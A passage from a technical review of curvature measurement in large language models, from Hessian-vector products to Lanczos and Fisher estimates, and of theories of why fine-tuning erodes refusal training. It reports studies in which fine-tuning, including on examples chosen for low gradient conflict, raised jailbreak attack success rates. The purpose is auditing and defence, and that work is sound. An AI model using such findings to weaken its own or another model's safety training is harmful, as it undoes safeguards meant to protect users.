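In practice the range was narrower. On Pythia-160M, outliers appeared only for step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, even though the theory allows 10⁻². An auditor who picks a bad step size gets a smooth, plausible spectrum without outliers and may wrongly conclude that the model has no steep directions. Repeating the measurement with several step sizes guards against this mistake.

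Rounding of the weights also limits how small the step can be, especially in larger models. A random vector of length 1 with 160 million entries has entries of about 0.00008, so a step of 10⁻⁵ along it changes each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the computer rounds most of these changes away. This may partly explain why 10⁻⁵ failed.

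For OpenAI's model of about 120 billion parameters, Granziol and Juarev used a step of 10⁻⁴, which would move each weight by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they kept the weights in 32 bits and scaled v to length 1, as their derivation assumes, rounding would have left many weights unchanged. This model's spectrum therefore needs to be recomputed with larger steps. But rounding can't fully explain its large negative eigenvalues, because Granziol found similar ones in a 70-billion-parameter model using exact products.

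### Power iteration and the Lanczos recurrence

Power iteration is the simplest way to estimate the largest eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually comes to dominate. This happens faster when the relative gap between the top two eigenvalues is larger. If they are 100 and 50 and the vector starts with equal components along both, the second component shrinks to 1% of the first within 7 steps. If they are 100 and 90, the same reduction takes 44 steps.

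The method needs little memory, but it converges to the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, whatever its sign. On Granziol's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, it would return an eigenvalue of about −82,200. An auditor can get the largest positive eigenvalue by computing Hv + 82,200v instead of Hv, which raises every eigenvalue by 82,200, and then subtracting 82,200 from the result. Kalra and colleagues warn that iterative methods can take hundreds of steps and sometimes fail to converge. They also note that most studies of sharpness have used models of around 10 million parameters.

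The Lanczos recurrence gets more out of the same products because it combines information from every step. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1, and step j goes as follows:

1. Multiply the current vector qⱼ by the Hessian.
2. Take the dot product of the result with qⱼ and call it αⱼ.
3. Subtract αⱼqⱼ and, after the first step, βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁.
4. Call the length of what remains βⱼ, and divide by it to get the next vector, qⱼ₊₁.

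After m steps, the α values on the diagonal and the β values on either side of it form a small m × m matrix T. The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, approximate those of the Hessian, and the largest and smallest usually become accurate first. In the two-weight example, starting from q₁ = (1, 1)/√2 gives α₁ = 50.005, β₁ = 49.995 and α₂ = 50.005. The resulting T has exactly the Hessian's eigenvalues, 100 and 0.01.

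Two steps are enough there because the model has only two weights. With billions of weights, ten steps return ten values. Apart from rounding error, the largest value can't exceed the true sharpness but may be below it, so an auditor should keep adding steps until the largest value stops rising.

### The whole spectrum and its sum

Each Ritz value has a weight, which is the squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T. In the two-weight example, both Ritz values have weight ½, so half of the eigenvalues are at 100 and half at 0.01. In a large model, a Ritz value usually represents a group of eigenvalues, and its weight estimates the fraction of all eigenvalues in that group. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) runs the recurrence from one or more random vectors and averages the weighted values to estimate the density of the spectrum.

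Studies differ widely in how they divide the work between vectors and steps. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 random vectors with 100 steps each on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Meterez and colleagues used one random vector with 1,200 steps and found that one was enough, because the number of steps limits the accuracy. Their rule of thumb is that the smallest eigenvalue m steps can resolve is the largest one divided by m². They also found that the Hessian's negative eigenvalues effectively halve the number of steps, since the recurrence has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle. Ten steps on the 70-billion-parameter model therefore count as five, and by this rule they resolve nothing smaller in magnitude than about 82,200/5² ≈ 3,300.

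Formal guarantees require many more random vectors. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bound the error in estimating the sum of the square roots of a matrix's eigenvalues, when those eigenvalues are all positive. Their bound requires almost 9,000 random vectors for a 95% probability of being within 10% of the true value. They call it overly conservative, and their measurements on Pythia-70M support this. Changing the random vector made almost no difference, while changing the sample of text made a visible one. For an auditor with a few hundred refusals, the choice of prompts is probably a larger source of error than the choice of random vectors.

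The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, takes less work to estimate. If the entries of v are +1 or −1 at random, vᵀHv equals the trace on average, so each random vector gives an estimate from a single product Hv. Finzi and colleagues bound the variance of one such estimate by three times the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the earlier example of a model with 168 million weights whose k-th eigenvalue is λ₁/k, the trace is about 19.5λ₁ and the standard error is at most 2.2λ₁, or about 11% of the trace. Averaging over a hundred vectors reduces this to about 1%.

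Negative eigenvalues reduce this accuracy because they cancel positive ones in the trace but not in the error. If the positive eigenvalues add up to 1,000 and the negative ones to −990, the trace is 10, and a random error of 20 is twice the answer. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its trace takes even less computation to estimate. The trace equals the average squared length of the gradient of log p(y|x) when the outputs y are sampled from the model, so estimating it requires no Hessian-vector products.

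### Seven hours and 77 terabytes

For SLQ, Granziol and Juarev give the total time as approximately

number of random vectors × Lanczos steps × time for two gradients.

The bookkeeping between products added less than 2% in their tests. At 22.2 seconds per product on the 32-billion-parameter model, ten steps from one vector take under four minutes. Meterez and colleagues' 1,200 steps would take about 7.4 hours, and Li and colleagues' 20,000 products would take more than five days. All of these use little compute compared with training such a model.

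Memory is a harder constraint. In exact arithmetic, every new Lanczos vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, although the recurrence subtracts only the last two. Rounding errors gradually break this orthogonality. New vectors then pick up the direction of an eigenvector the recurrence has already resolved, and its eigenvalue appears as a false duplicate, or "ghost". Ghosts leave the largest eigenvalue roughly unchanged but inflate the number of outliers.

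Granziol found several ghosts after 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and advises stopping before step 20. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps. Even the ten-step spectrum of the 70-billion-parameter model may contain a ghost. On news text, its second most negative value, about −71,500, was close to the most negative, −72,200, and had a weight of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A genuine single eigenvalue among 70 billion should have a weight of around 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, about ten thousand times larger. A random starting vector would give it a weight as small as the one observed less than 1% of the time.

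The fix is to store every Lanczos vector and, at each step, subtract from the new vector its overlap with each stored one. For Meterez and colleagues' small model, the stored vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. For a model with 32 billion weights, 1,200 vectors at 16 bits per entry would take about 77 terabytes, the combined memory of about 960 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Granziol and Juarev suggest moving some of this data to ordinary memory or disk, but have not tried it.

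Storing the vectors in 16 bits may also not be accurate enough. Granziol and Juarev found that storing them in bfloat16 hardly changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, as long as the other arithmetic used 32 bits. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with fp16, a different 16-bit format, and returned to 32-bit storage. One likely reason is that fp16 becomes imprecise below about 0.00006, and a typical entry of a unit vector with 168 million entries is only slightly larger than that. Their spectra also included much smaller eigenvalues, where errors matter more. If the vectors need 32 bits, they will take up 154 terabytes instead of 77.

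### Measuring each layer separately

An auditor can save memory by treating each layer as if the others were fixed. But when Granziol and Juarev compared this shortcut with full Hessian-vector products on Qwen-0.6B, it missed most of the effect, with a relative error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of 0.31.

Their figures for the 1.3-billion-parameter coding model are even worse, with an error of 1.21 and a similarity close to zero, but they are less trustworthy. Within a layer, the full product is the sum of a part from changes inside the layer and a part from changes elsewhere. With a random vector, these parts should be nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the relative error and the cosine similarity should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.98 for Qwen-0.6B but 1.47 for the coding model. Something other than curvature must have affected the coding model's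 measurement, and rounding is a good candidate, because the average difference between the two products was only 0.004, smaller than the error of about 0.01 that Granziol and Juarev expect of products in bfloat16.

Random vectors also test the shortcut only for an average direction, so the error in the sharpness could be larger or smaller. Suppose each of 28 layers has a top curvature of 1, and the Hessian entry linking the steepest directions of any two layers is 0.3. The sharpness is 1 when measured layer by layer, but 1 + 27 × 0.3 = 9.1 when all the layers move together. Layer-by-layer figures can still be compared across checkpoints of one model if the links between layers stay about the same, but fine-tuning could change those links.

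### The bias of the empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher shrinks faster than the true curvature as the model fits its fixed targets. In the earlier one-weight example, when the probability p of refusing rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the Hessian falls about ninefold and the empirical Fisher a hundredfold. The empirical Fisher underestimates the curvature at both values, but at p = 0.1 it is nine times too large. An auditor who used it to compare a hesitant model with a confident one would therefore exaggerate the difference in their curvature.

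*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one when the model fits its data exactly. This does little to help an auditor who ranks models, because rankings depend on ratios. In the example, both matrices approach zero as p approaches 1, but the ratio of the empirical Fisher to the true one also approaches zero. *Less is MoE* (2026) uses the empirical Fisher to decide which parts of a language model to remove. It warns that the bias can be considerable when a frozen, pre-trained model is scored on separate data, as it is in a safety audit.

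*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several versions of the Fisher matrix by how well they prevent forgetting. Small image classifiers learned five tasks in a row, with a penalty on changing weights that had a high Fisher value on earlier tasks. On the harder of two benchmarks, final average accuracy was 69.5% without the penalty, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.8% with a Fisher estimated from one sampled model output per example, and 84.9% with the exact Fisher.

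The bias did little harm in that experiment, but Van de Ven tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each version, which corrects for any overall error in scale. An auditor who reads the estimate directly has no such correction. Sampling took the same time as using fixed targets, 817 seconds, so speed, the usual reason for choosing the empirical Fisher, is a weak one. The exact version needs a gradient for every possible output, which is feasible with two classes per task but not with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. For a language model, a program can sample a token from the model's own probabilities at each position of the refusal, with almost no extra computation.

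The order of squaring and adding also causes confusion. The definition squares each example's gradient and then averages, but popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch and square the total. On the easier benchmark, the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one did. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) justifies batched squares as the diagonal of a related Fisher matrix, but they too are biased when the targets are fixed. The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of such squares, so a developer gets them without extra computation. An outside auditor usually has to compute them, because developers tend to release weights without the optimiser's state.

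### Compressing gradients with random projection

A Fisher matrix built from n gradients has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, which can be calculated from the dot products between the gradients without Lanczos steps. For 330 refusals and 32 billion weights, though, the gradients would fill 21 terabytes at 16 bits per entry. Random projection reduces this storage by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to k numbers and roughly preserves the dot products.

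The compression adds noise to the eigenvalues. Suppose the 330 gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, so that all 330 eigenvalues equal 1 in suitable units. Random-matrix theory predicts that compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers would spread the eigenvalues from about 0.51 to 1.65. The largest would look like a steep direction, although the original matrix has none. With 100,000 numbers per gradient, the range narrows to between 0.89 and 1.12, and the compressed gradients still take only about 130 megabytes. At that size, the noise is manageable, but an auditor comparing two models needs to use the same k and number of prompts for both.

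### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues' critical sharpness, 2/η_c, avoids Hessian-vector products. Here η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would increase the loss. To find it, the program tries the update at an initial learning rate and computes the loss. If the loss is lower than before, the program keeps doubling the learning rate until the loss exceeds its starting value. If the loss is higher, it keeps halving the learning rate until the loss no longer exceeds that value. This brackets η_c, and the program then repeatedly halves the bracket until its ends are within about 6% of each other. With a good first guess, the search takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss but no gradients.

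The method measures curvature along only one direction. If the loss is quadratic and the update follows the gradient, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. In the two-weight example, at x = 0.0001 and y = 10, the gradient is (0.01, 0.1) and the critical sharpness is about 1, although the largest eigenvalue is 100. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first, then jumped. They also cite earlier experiments in which η_c reached 40 divided by the largest eigenvalue, making critical sharpness a twentieth of that eigenvalue.

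An outsider needs much more compute than six forward passes, because the search depends on an update direction. Kalra and colleagues didn't have the optimiser's state for OLMo-2 7B, so at each checkpoint they first computed gradients for 100 steps, without changing the weights, to rebuild Adam's running averages. They then averaged critical sharpness over another 100 steps. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a gradient, the whole procedure takes as long as about 400 gradients, or 200 Lanczos steps on the same batch. The dependence on direction helps when the auditor knows what update to expect, as in the relative version that Kalra and colleagues applied to data mixtures.

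### What is dependable at 100 billion parameters

The largest eigenvalue can be estimated at this scale. Ten to twenty matrix-vector products take minutes or hours, and an eigenvalue far above the rest emerges quickly. The published values for the 70-billion-parameter model probably have the right order of magnitude for the text used, since they come from exact products and large negative values recurred on different texts. The result for the 120-billion-parameter model is weaker because it comes from one run of ten steps on 64-token sequences, with a step size that may have been too small.

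The trace of the Fisher matrix should be even easier to estimate, because the relative error from random vectors tends to shrink as models grow. If a Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, they could cancel the positive ones and make its trace meaningless.

The estimated density of the spectrum is unreliable because it rests on only ten Ritz values. These give the range of the eigenvalues and show that most are relatively close to zero, but they don't show how fast the eigenvalues fall off or how many outliers there are. The most detailed measurement, by Meterez and colleagues, is on a model about 700 times smaller.

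Eigenvector estimates are the least reliable, although an auditor needs them to tell whether fine-tuning will move the weights in a steep direction. Storing one eigenvector takes 240 gigabytes for a 120-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per entry, and computing many of them accurately requires storing all the Lanczos vectors. Eigenvectors also converge more slowly than eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues are close together, small errors mix their eigenvectors, so the estimated direction can be poor even when the sharpness estimate is good.

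| Method | Quantity obtained | Cost | Known error | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian-vector product | Hv | About two gradients, plus extra memory | Rounding only | 70 billion (Granziol) |
| Central difference of gradients | Hv | Two gradients | Outliers vanish if the step is too large or too small | About 120 billion (Granziol and Juarev) |
| Power iteration | Eigenvalue of largest magnitude and its eigenvector | One product per step, sometimes hundreds of steps | Slow when the top eigenvalues are close; may return a negative one | Mostly around 10 million (Kalra and colleagues) |
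| Lanczos, about 10 steps | Extreme eigenvalues | About 10 products | Can underestimate the largest; possible duplicates | About 120 billion (Granziol and Juarev) |
| SLQ, 100 steps from each of 200 vectors | Density | 20,000 products | Poor resolution near zero | 1 billion (Li and colleagues) |
| SLQ, 1,200 steps with all vectors stored | Density and approximate eigenvectors | 1,200 products and 1,200 stored vectors | Resolves eigenvalues down to roughly a millionth of the largest | 168 million, including embeddings (Meterez and colleagues) |
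| Random vectors for the trace | Sum of eigenvalues | One product per vector | Large when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel | 70 million, for the sum of square roots (Finzi and colleagues) |
| Layer-by-layer Hessian | Curvature within each layer | One product per layer and vector | Relative error 0.94 on random vectors in a 0.6-billion model | 1.3 billion (Granziol and Juarev) |
| Empirical Fisher | Approximate curvature on fixed targets | One gradient per example | Shrinks as the model fits the targets | 8 billion, layer by layer (Guo and colleagues) |
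| Critical sharpness | Curvature along one update | Five or six forward passes, once the update is known | Can be far below the largest eigenvalue | 7 billion (Kalra and colleagues) |

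## Theory: when curvature should predict that safety training is undone

Geometry gives a reason to expect that fine-tuning on unrelated data leaves refusals intact. If only a few of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can move matter for safety, an update that has nothing to do with safety should hardly touch them. Springer and colleagues make this precise. Let F be the Fisher matrix on safety data and n the number of weights, and suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance s in a completely random direction. The safety loss then rises on average by

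s²/(2n) × trace(F).

A random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all n eigenvectors, so each eigenvalue counts with a weight of only 1/n.

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and F has eight eigenvalues of 100 and the rest are zero. The trace is 800, and a random step of length 1 raises the safety loss by about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on average. A step of the same length along one of the eight steep eigenvectors raises it by 50, a billion times as much. The chance that a random step raises the loss by even ten times the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

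Real fine-tuning moves the weights further than 1, but a random move of the same length would still barely raise the safety loss. When Guo and colleagues tuned models on 100 examples, each run took 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. If they used Adam, each weight moved by at most about 0.00125, and all 8 billion weights together moved a distance of at most about 112. A random move of that length would raise the safety loss in this example by about 0.0006, yet their models lost most of their refusals.

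The reassurance depends on the other eigenvalues being very close to zero. If they averaged even 0.0001, the trace would be about 800,000, and the same random move would raise the safety loss by about 0.6. But treating the update as random still doesn't explain why the data matter. It implies that two updates of equal length do about equal damage, whereas Cao and colleagues found that training on Alpaca weakened refusals in nearly every model and training on school maths did so in very few. Springer and colleagues also cite a pruning study in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

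### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning may avoid the sensitive directions at first and then curve into them. Let g and H be the gradient and the Hessian of the downstream loss at the safety-trained weights, and let M be the space spanned by the d steepest eigenvectors of F. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the later eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number ε.
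2. Initial orthogonality: the part of g that lies in M has length at most ε, so the first step of fine-tuning hardly affects safety.
3. Curvature coupling: the vector Hg has a part in M, and after multiplication by the square root of F that part has length at least γ.

The third part comes from following the path of fine-tuning to second order. Treat fine-tuning as gradient flow, the limit of very many very small steps, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate H × (−g), so the path has acceleration Hg:

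θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The safety loss, ½ × 100x², depends only on x, and the downstream loss is −y − 0.2xy. At the start, the downstream loss has no slope along x, so fine-tuning raises only y. Once y has risen, raising x also lowers the downstream loss, so x begins to rise too. To second order in fine-tuning time t, y = t and x = 0.1t², which gives a safety loss of 0.5t⁴.

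If the downstream loss is instead −y − 0.1x, its gradient overlaps with the sensitive direction from the start, so x = 0.1t and the safety loss is 0.5t².

| Training time t | Safety loss with coupling only | Safety loss with direct overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 in the first case and by 4 in the second. Springer and colleagues suggest that this steep growth explains why refusals hold for several steps and then seem to fail all at once. But the damage from coupling grows slowly at first. In the example, a slope along x a tenth as large as the slope along y does more damage than the coupling at every time before t = 1.

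### Deriving the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues get their law from two theorems. The first puts a floor under the damage from a move Δ into the sensitive space. If P is the projection onto M, the safety loss rises by at least ½‖F^½PΔ‖², minus an error of order ‖Δ‖³. The second says how fast the path enters that space:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ(0))‖ ≥ ½γt² − √λ₁ εt − an error of order t³,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. (The theorem as stated leaves out the factor √λ₁, but the proof includes it. The sharper the safety loss, the closer to orthogonal the first step has to be.) Leaving the errors aside and putting the second result into the first gives ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. In the two-weight example, Hg has length 0.2 along x, the square root of the curvature is 10, and so γ = 2. The formula gives 0.5t⁴, as it should.

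In the corollary, the damage instead grows as λγ²t⁴. This counts the sharpness twice, because γ in the formal condition already includes the square root of F. In the example, the extra factor would make the damage a hundred times too large. The mistake seems to come from an informal version of the second theorem, which measures the drift into M by the plain length of PHg, without weighting by F. If coupling were defined that way, the factor λ would be correct. The proof in the paper's appendix correctly arrives at γ²t⁴.

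For a single model, λ is a constant, so the difference doesn't show in the notation. It matters when comparing models. With the drift held fixed, a model ten times as sharp should lose ten times as much safety, but a reader who combined the corollary with the formal definition of γ would expect it to lose a hundred times as much.

The proof has a more serious gap in its error terms. The weights move a distance proportional to t, so the first theorem's error is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The proof subtracts this t³ error from a t⁴ term, so its conclusion that the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ doesn't follow.

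The argument can be repaired if the downstream gradient has no overlap with F at all, in the bulk as well as in M. The log-probabilities of the model's answers to safety prompts then don't change to first order in t. Their changes grow as t², and since the divergence between old and new outputs is about half the mean square of those changes, it grows as t⁴. But the change in each log-probability now has two parts:

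½t² × (∇log p · Hg + gᵀ∇²log p g).

The first part is the coupling. The second arises because a network's outputs are curved functions of its weights, so even a straight move along g eventually changes the outputs. Suppose the safety loss in the example is ½ × 100(x + cy²)², which has the same curvature at the start for every c. With c = 0.1, the two parts add up, and the damage is 2t⁴ instead of 0.5t⁴. With c = −0.1, they cancel, and the coupling does no damage at order t⁴. With c = 0.1 and no coupling, the damage is again 0.5t⁴.

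Fourth-power growth is a reasonable expectation for a gradient that starts out orthogonal to everything safety depends on, because exact cancellation would be a coincidence. But γ alone doesn't determine the size of that growth. The second part disappears if the model's output scores are close to linear in its weights during fine-tuning, which has to be tested empirically.

### Is the model at an optimum, and is the first step harmless?

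Springer and colleagues offer a weaker condition in place of optimality on safety data. It requires the safety loss to rise by at least ½ΔᵀFΔ, up to a cubic error, for every small parameter change Δ. This still requires the gradient of the safety loss to be zero at the starting point, because otherwise a small enough step against the gradient would lower the loss and violate the condition.

A model with unfinished safety training doesn't meet this condition. If its safety loss has gradient b, fine-tuning changes that loss at the rate −b·g from the start. This change is proportional to t, so early on it outweighs anything that grows as t² or t⁴. The sign of b·g determines whether the change is harmful or helpful, and no measure of curvature captures that sign.

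*NeuronGuard* (2026), which describes a defence for fine-tuning services, reports that the gradients on the user's data and on safety data had a negative inner product in a large fraction of steps, so that progress on one came at the expense of the other. This suggests that first-order effects are common during fine-tuning. But two random directions also have a negative inner product half the time, so the sign alone is little evidence of how large the conflict is.

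Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether avoiding conflict protects safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to the gradient on openly harmful examples, then fine-tuned on the 100 least similar. In a Llama model with safety training on 256 extra examples, the attack success rate rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. With a second selection method, the low-conflict examples raised the rate more than random ones did in one model, to 70.6% against 63.4%. Every low-conflict set left the rate at 52% or higher.

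Either coupling or a small remaining overlap with the steep directions of the safety Fisher matrix would explain why data chosen for low conflict still break refusals. Some overlap could remain because the ranking compares gradients with those of harmful answers, not with the steep directions, and the example above shows how much damage a slope of one tenth can do. A plot of safety loss against training time could distinguish the two explanations, since coupling implies growth as t⁴ and overlap implies growth as t². Springer and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish them because they compare finished runs.

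The optimiser is another reason to doubt that the first step is harmless. Gradient flow moves the weights along −g, but most developers fine-tune with Adam, whose first step moves every weight by about the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, and the sensitive direction (1, −2) is orthogonal to the downstream gradient (2, 1). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), up to sign, and its component in the sensitive direction is about 32% of its length. The damage therefore grows as t² from the start, even though the gradient meets the orthogonality condition. Large models have many more weights over which such overlaps can average out, but an auditor checking orthogonality should still use the optimiser's update instead of the raw gradient.

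### How short is a short time?

The theory assumes that the losses are close to quadratic over the distance that fine-tuning covers, and that the path is close to its second-order expansion in t. The second assumption is much stricter.

Along an eigenvector of the downstream Hessian with curvature h, gradient flow moves the weight a distance proportional to 1 − e^(−ht) in time t. The expansion replaces this with ht − ½(ht)², which is about 5% too low at ht = 0.5 and falls to zero at ht = 2, when the weight has moved 86% of the way to its minimum. If a developer trained the model by plain gradient descent and finished at the edge of stability, the curvature is about 2 divided by the learning rate. Fine-tuning on a similar loss at a tenth of that learning rate then adds about 0.2 to ht at each step, so the expansion starts to fail after about three steps.

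Growth as t⁴ can describe only the beginning of a run. Multiplying g by H gives extra weight to the steepest directions of the downstream loss, and the weights reach their minimum along those directions first and then stop. Extrapolating t⁴ growth to hundreds of steps would therefore greatly overstate the damage.

The quadratic approximation holds for longer. Late in training, Meterez and colleagues could use it to predict a tenth of a run, or 300 million tokens, which is far more than most fine-tuning uses. They also tried a milder approximation that makes only the network's output scores linear in the weights and keeps the usual loss. In the model trained on one sequence at a time, starting 70% of the way through the run, the milder approximation stayed accurate for 4.5% of the run and the quadratic one for only 1.0%. The quadratic approximation seems to break down at first because the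 loss is a curved function of the outputs, and only later because the outputs are curved functions of the weights.

This is a particular worry for refusals. Suppose a model's probability of refusing is a logistic function of a single weight, currently at 5, so that it refuses 99.3% of the time. The Fisher information there is only 0.0066. If fine-tuning lowers the weight to 0, the model refuses half the time. The quadratic formula predicts a safety loss of 0.08, but the true value is 0.65. The curvature is low at the start because the model is confident, and it rises steeply as the weight falls.

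*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports an error in the same direction for the pre-training loss, measured along the straight line from a pre-trained OLMo model to a version fine-tuned on news classification. The loss was more sensitive to this change in weights than its Hessian implied, and the paper concludes that rising sharpness alone doesn't explain why models with more pre-training degrade more when fine-tuned. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the outputs as linear in the weights throughout fine-tuning, but notes that earlier experiments found that this holds only some of the time.

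The sensitive space M also rotates as the weights move. Springer and colleagues account for this in an appendix and conclude that the law still holds if γ exceeds a constant ρ that measures the rotation, though their own inequality requires γ to exceed 2ρ. The rotation can be fast when the d-th eigenvalue of F is close to the next one. In the earlier power-law example, where the k-th eigenvalue is λ₁/k, the eighth and ninth differ by only λ₁/72.

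### Why should the path bend towards the steep directions?

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but this holds only if there is coupling, which their condition assumes rather than derives. The reassuring argument about g also applies to Hg. If Hg pointed in a random direction in the 8-billion-weight model, only about a billionth of its squared length would fall in the eight steep directions, and the damage from coupling would be no greater than the random-update formula already allows. For the theory to explain anything, Hg must lean strongly towards M while g does not.

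Fine-tuning can leave safety unchanged at first and alter it later if two opposite contributions to safety cancel in the gradient g. Suppose the downstream loss has curvature 10 along direction a and 1 along direction b, safety depends on a + b, and g is a − b. At the start, fine-tuning moves the weights equally far along −a and +b, so a + b stays the same. But the slope along a flattens ten times as fast, so movement along a slows down first and a + b starts to change. The product of the Hessian H and the gradient reflects this change, because Hg is 10a − b, which has a large component along a + b.

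One possible reason for such a cancellation is that safety and downstream tasks share the same steep directions. In the small model of Meterez and colleagues, many of the steepest directions for ordinary text lay in the layer that turns internal states into token scores, which refusals must also pass through. But gradients tend to lie mostly in the steep directions of their own loss. If safety shared those directions, g would probably overlap with M, and the damage would be direct. Shared steep directions therefore support ordinary overlap more than the combination of orthogonality and coupling that the fourth-power law assumes.

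### Estimating the coupling with one Hessian-vector product

An auditor could measure whether the coupling is large, because the theory uses the downstream Hessian only in the product Hg, which is a single Hessian-vector product. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) computes such a product in about 5 seconds on an Apple processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights. Springer and colleagues describe second-order analysis of this kind as computationally prohibitive, which is true of computing the full Hessian. They also suggest that practitioners estimate γ before training, but they report no measured value of it.

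The projection onto M might seem to require the eigenvectors of F, which are expensive, but an auditor can do without them. For any vector v, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the model's own answers to safety prompts change as the weights move along v. The whole estimate then takes five steps:

1. Compute the gradient g on a sample of downstream data.
2. Use a central difference of gradients along g to get v = Hg.
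3. Let the original model answer a set of safety prompts.
4. Shift the weights slightly along +v and −v, and compute the log-probability of each answer at both points.
5. Divide each difference by the total shift, square it and average over the answers.

The result is at least γ², because it covers every direction of F instead of only the steepest d. This is useful because movement in the bulk also does damage. Repeating the last two steps with g in place of v gives the direct overlap, gᵀFg, and the early damage is ½t²gᵀFg. Comparing the two results shows which mechanism should dominate at a given t.

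The product takes about 22 seconds at the speed Granziol and Juarev measured on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the other steps should add a few minutes at most. The result still has the usual finite-difference errors.

Unlike the sharpness of a checkpoint, these estimates depend on the downstream data, so they could in principle distinguish Alpaca from school maths on the same model, and OLMo-2-13B from the models that fine-tuning on maths did not harm. But an auditor who doesn't know the future data has to try several likely datasets. For fine-tuning with Adam, the auditor would also have to replace g with Adam's update in the first-order estimate, and v with the acceleration that results from that update.

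### Tangent-space overlap

A different theory supports a similar warning without coupling. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues ask when fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs, which they call spillover. They assume squared loss, gradient descent and "lazy" fine-tuning, in which the weights move so little that the outputs are nearly linear in them.

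Under these assumptions, fine-tuning can move the weights only within the tangent space, the space spanned by the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Let r be the size of the initial error on those examples, and let σ be the largest amount by which the outputs there can change per unit of movement. Removing the error then requires a move of length at least r/σ. Suppose also that every unit move within the tangent space changes the outputs on some other population by at least κ, as a root mean square. Awasthi and colleagues call κ the tangent-space overlap. In the linear case, the spillover, which is half the mean squared change in those outputs, is at least

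½(κr/σ)².

With r = 1, σ = 10 and κ = 2, the weights must move at least 0.1, and the spillover is at least 0.02. For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove the same formula with an unspecified constant in place of ½, if the initial error is small enough.

The matrix that defines κ is closely related to the Fisher matrix, and for squared loss the two are the same up to scale. When κ is computed on safety prompts, κ² is therefore the lowest safety curvature of any direction in the tangent space. The downstream gradient lies in this space, so if κ is positive, there is direct overlap from the first step and the damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues' second condition excludes this case.

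The two theories can hardly both apply to the same model. By a standard result on eigenvalues, the lowest curvature within a space of r dimensions can't exceed the r-th largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix. If safety depends on only eight steep directions and the tangent space has more than eight dimensions, κ² is no larger than the ninth eigenvalue, which is close to zero. A single 50-token answer, scored over a vocabulary of 128,000, has 6.4 million outputs. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound weakens as the number of examples grows, but for language models it may be uninformative with even one example.

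An auditor can still use the reasoning behind the bound by replacing the lowest curvature in the tangent space with the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning takes. The paper's experiments, on linear models and a small network with one attention layer, support this emphasis on direction. Each experiment pre-trained a model on two populations of inputs, fine-tuned it on a few relabeled examples from one, and measured the change on the other. This spillover rose with the number of input directions that the populations shared. In another test, it rose as the second population moved further from the fine-tuning examples, which rules out simple similarity of inputs as the cause. Penalizing movement of the weights from their starting point reduced that movement substantially, but spillover was still large when the populations shared many directions.

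However, spillover is a change in outputs, and not every change is harmful. A model could reword all its refusals, causing large spillover, and still refuse.

### The rescaling objection

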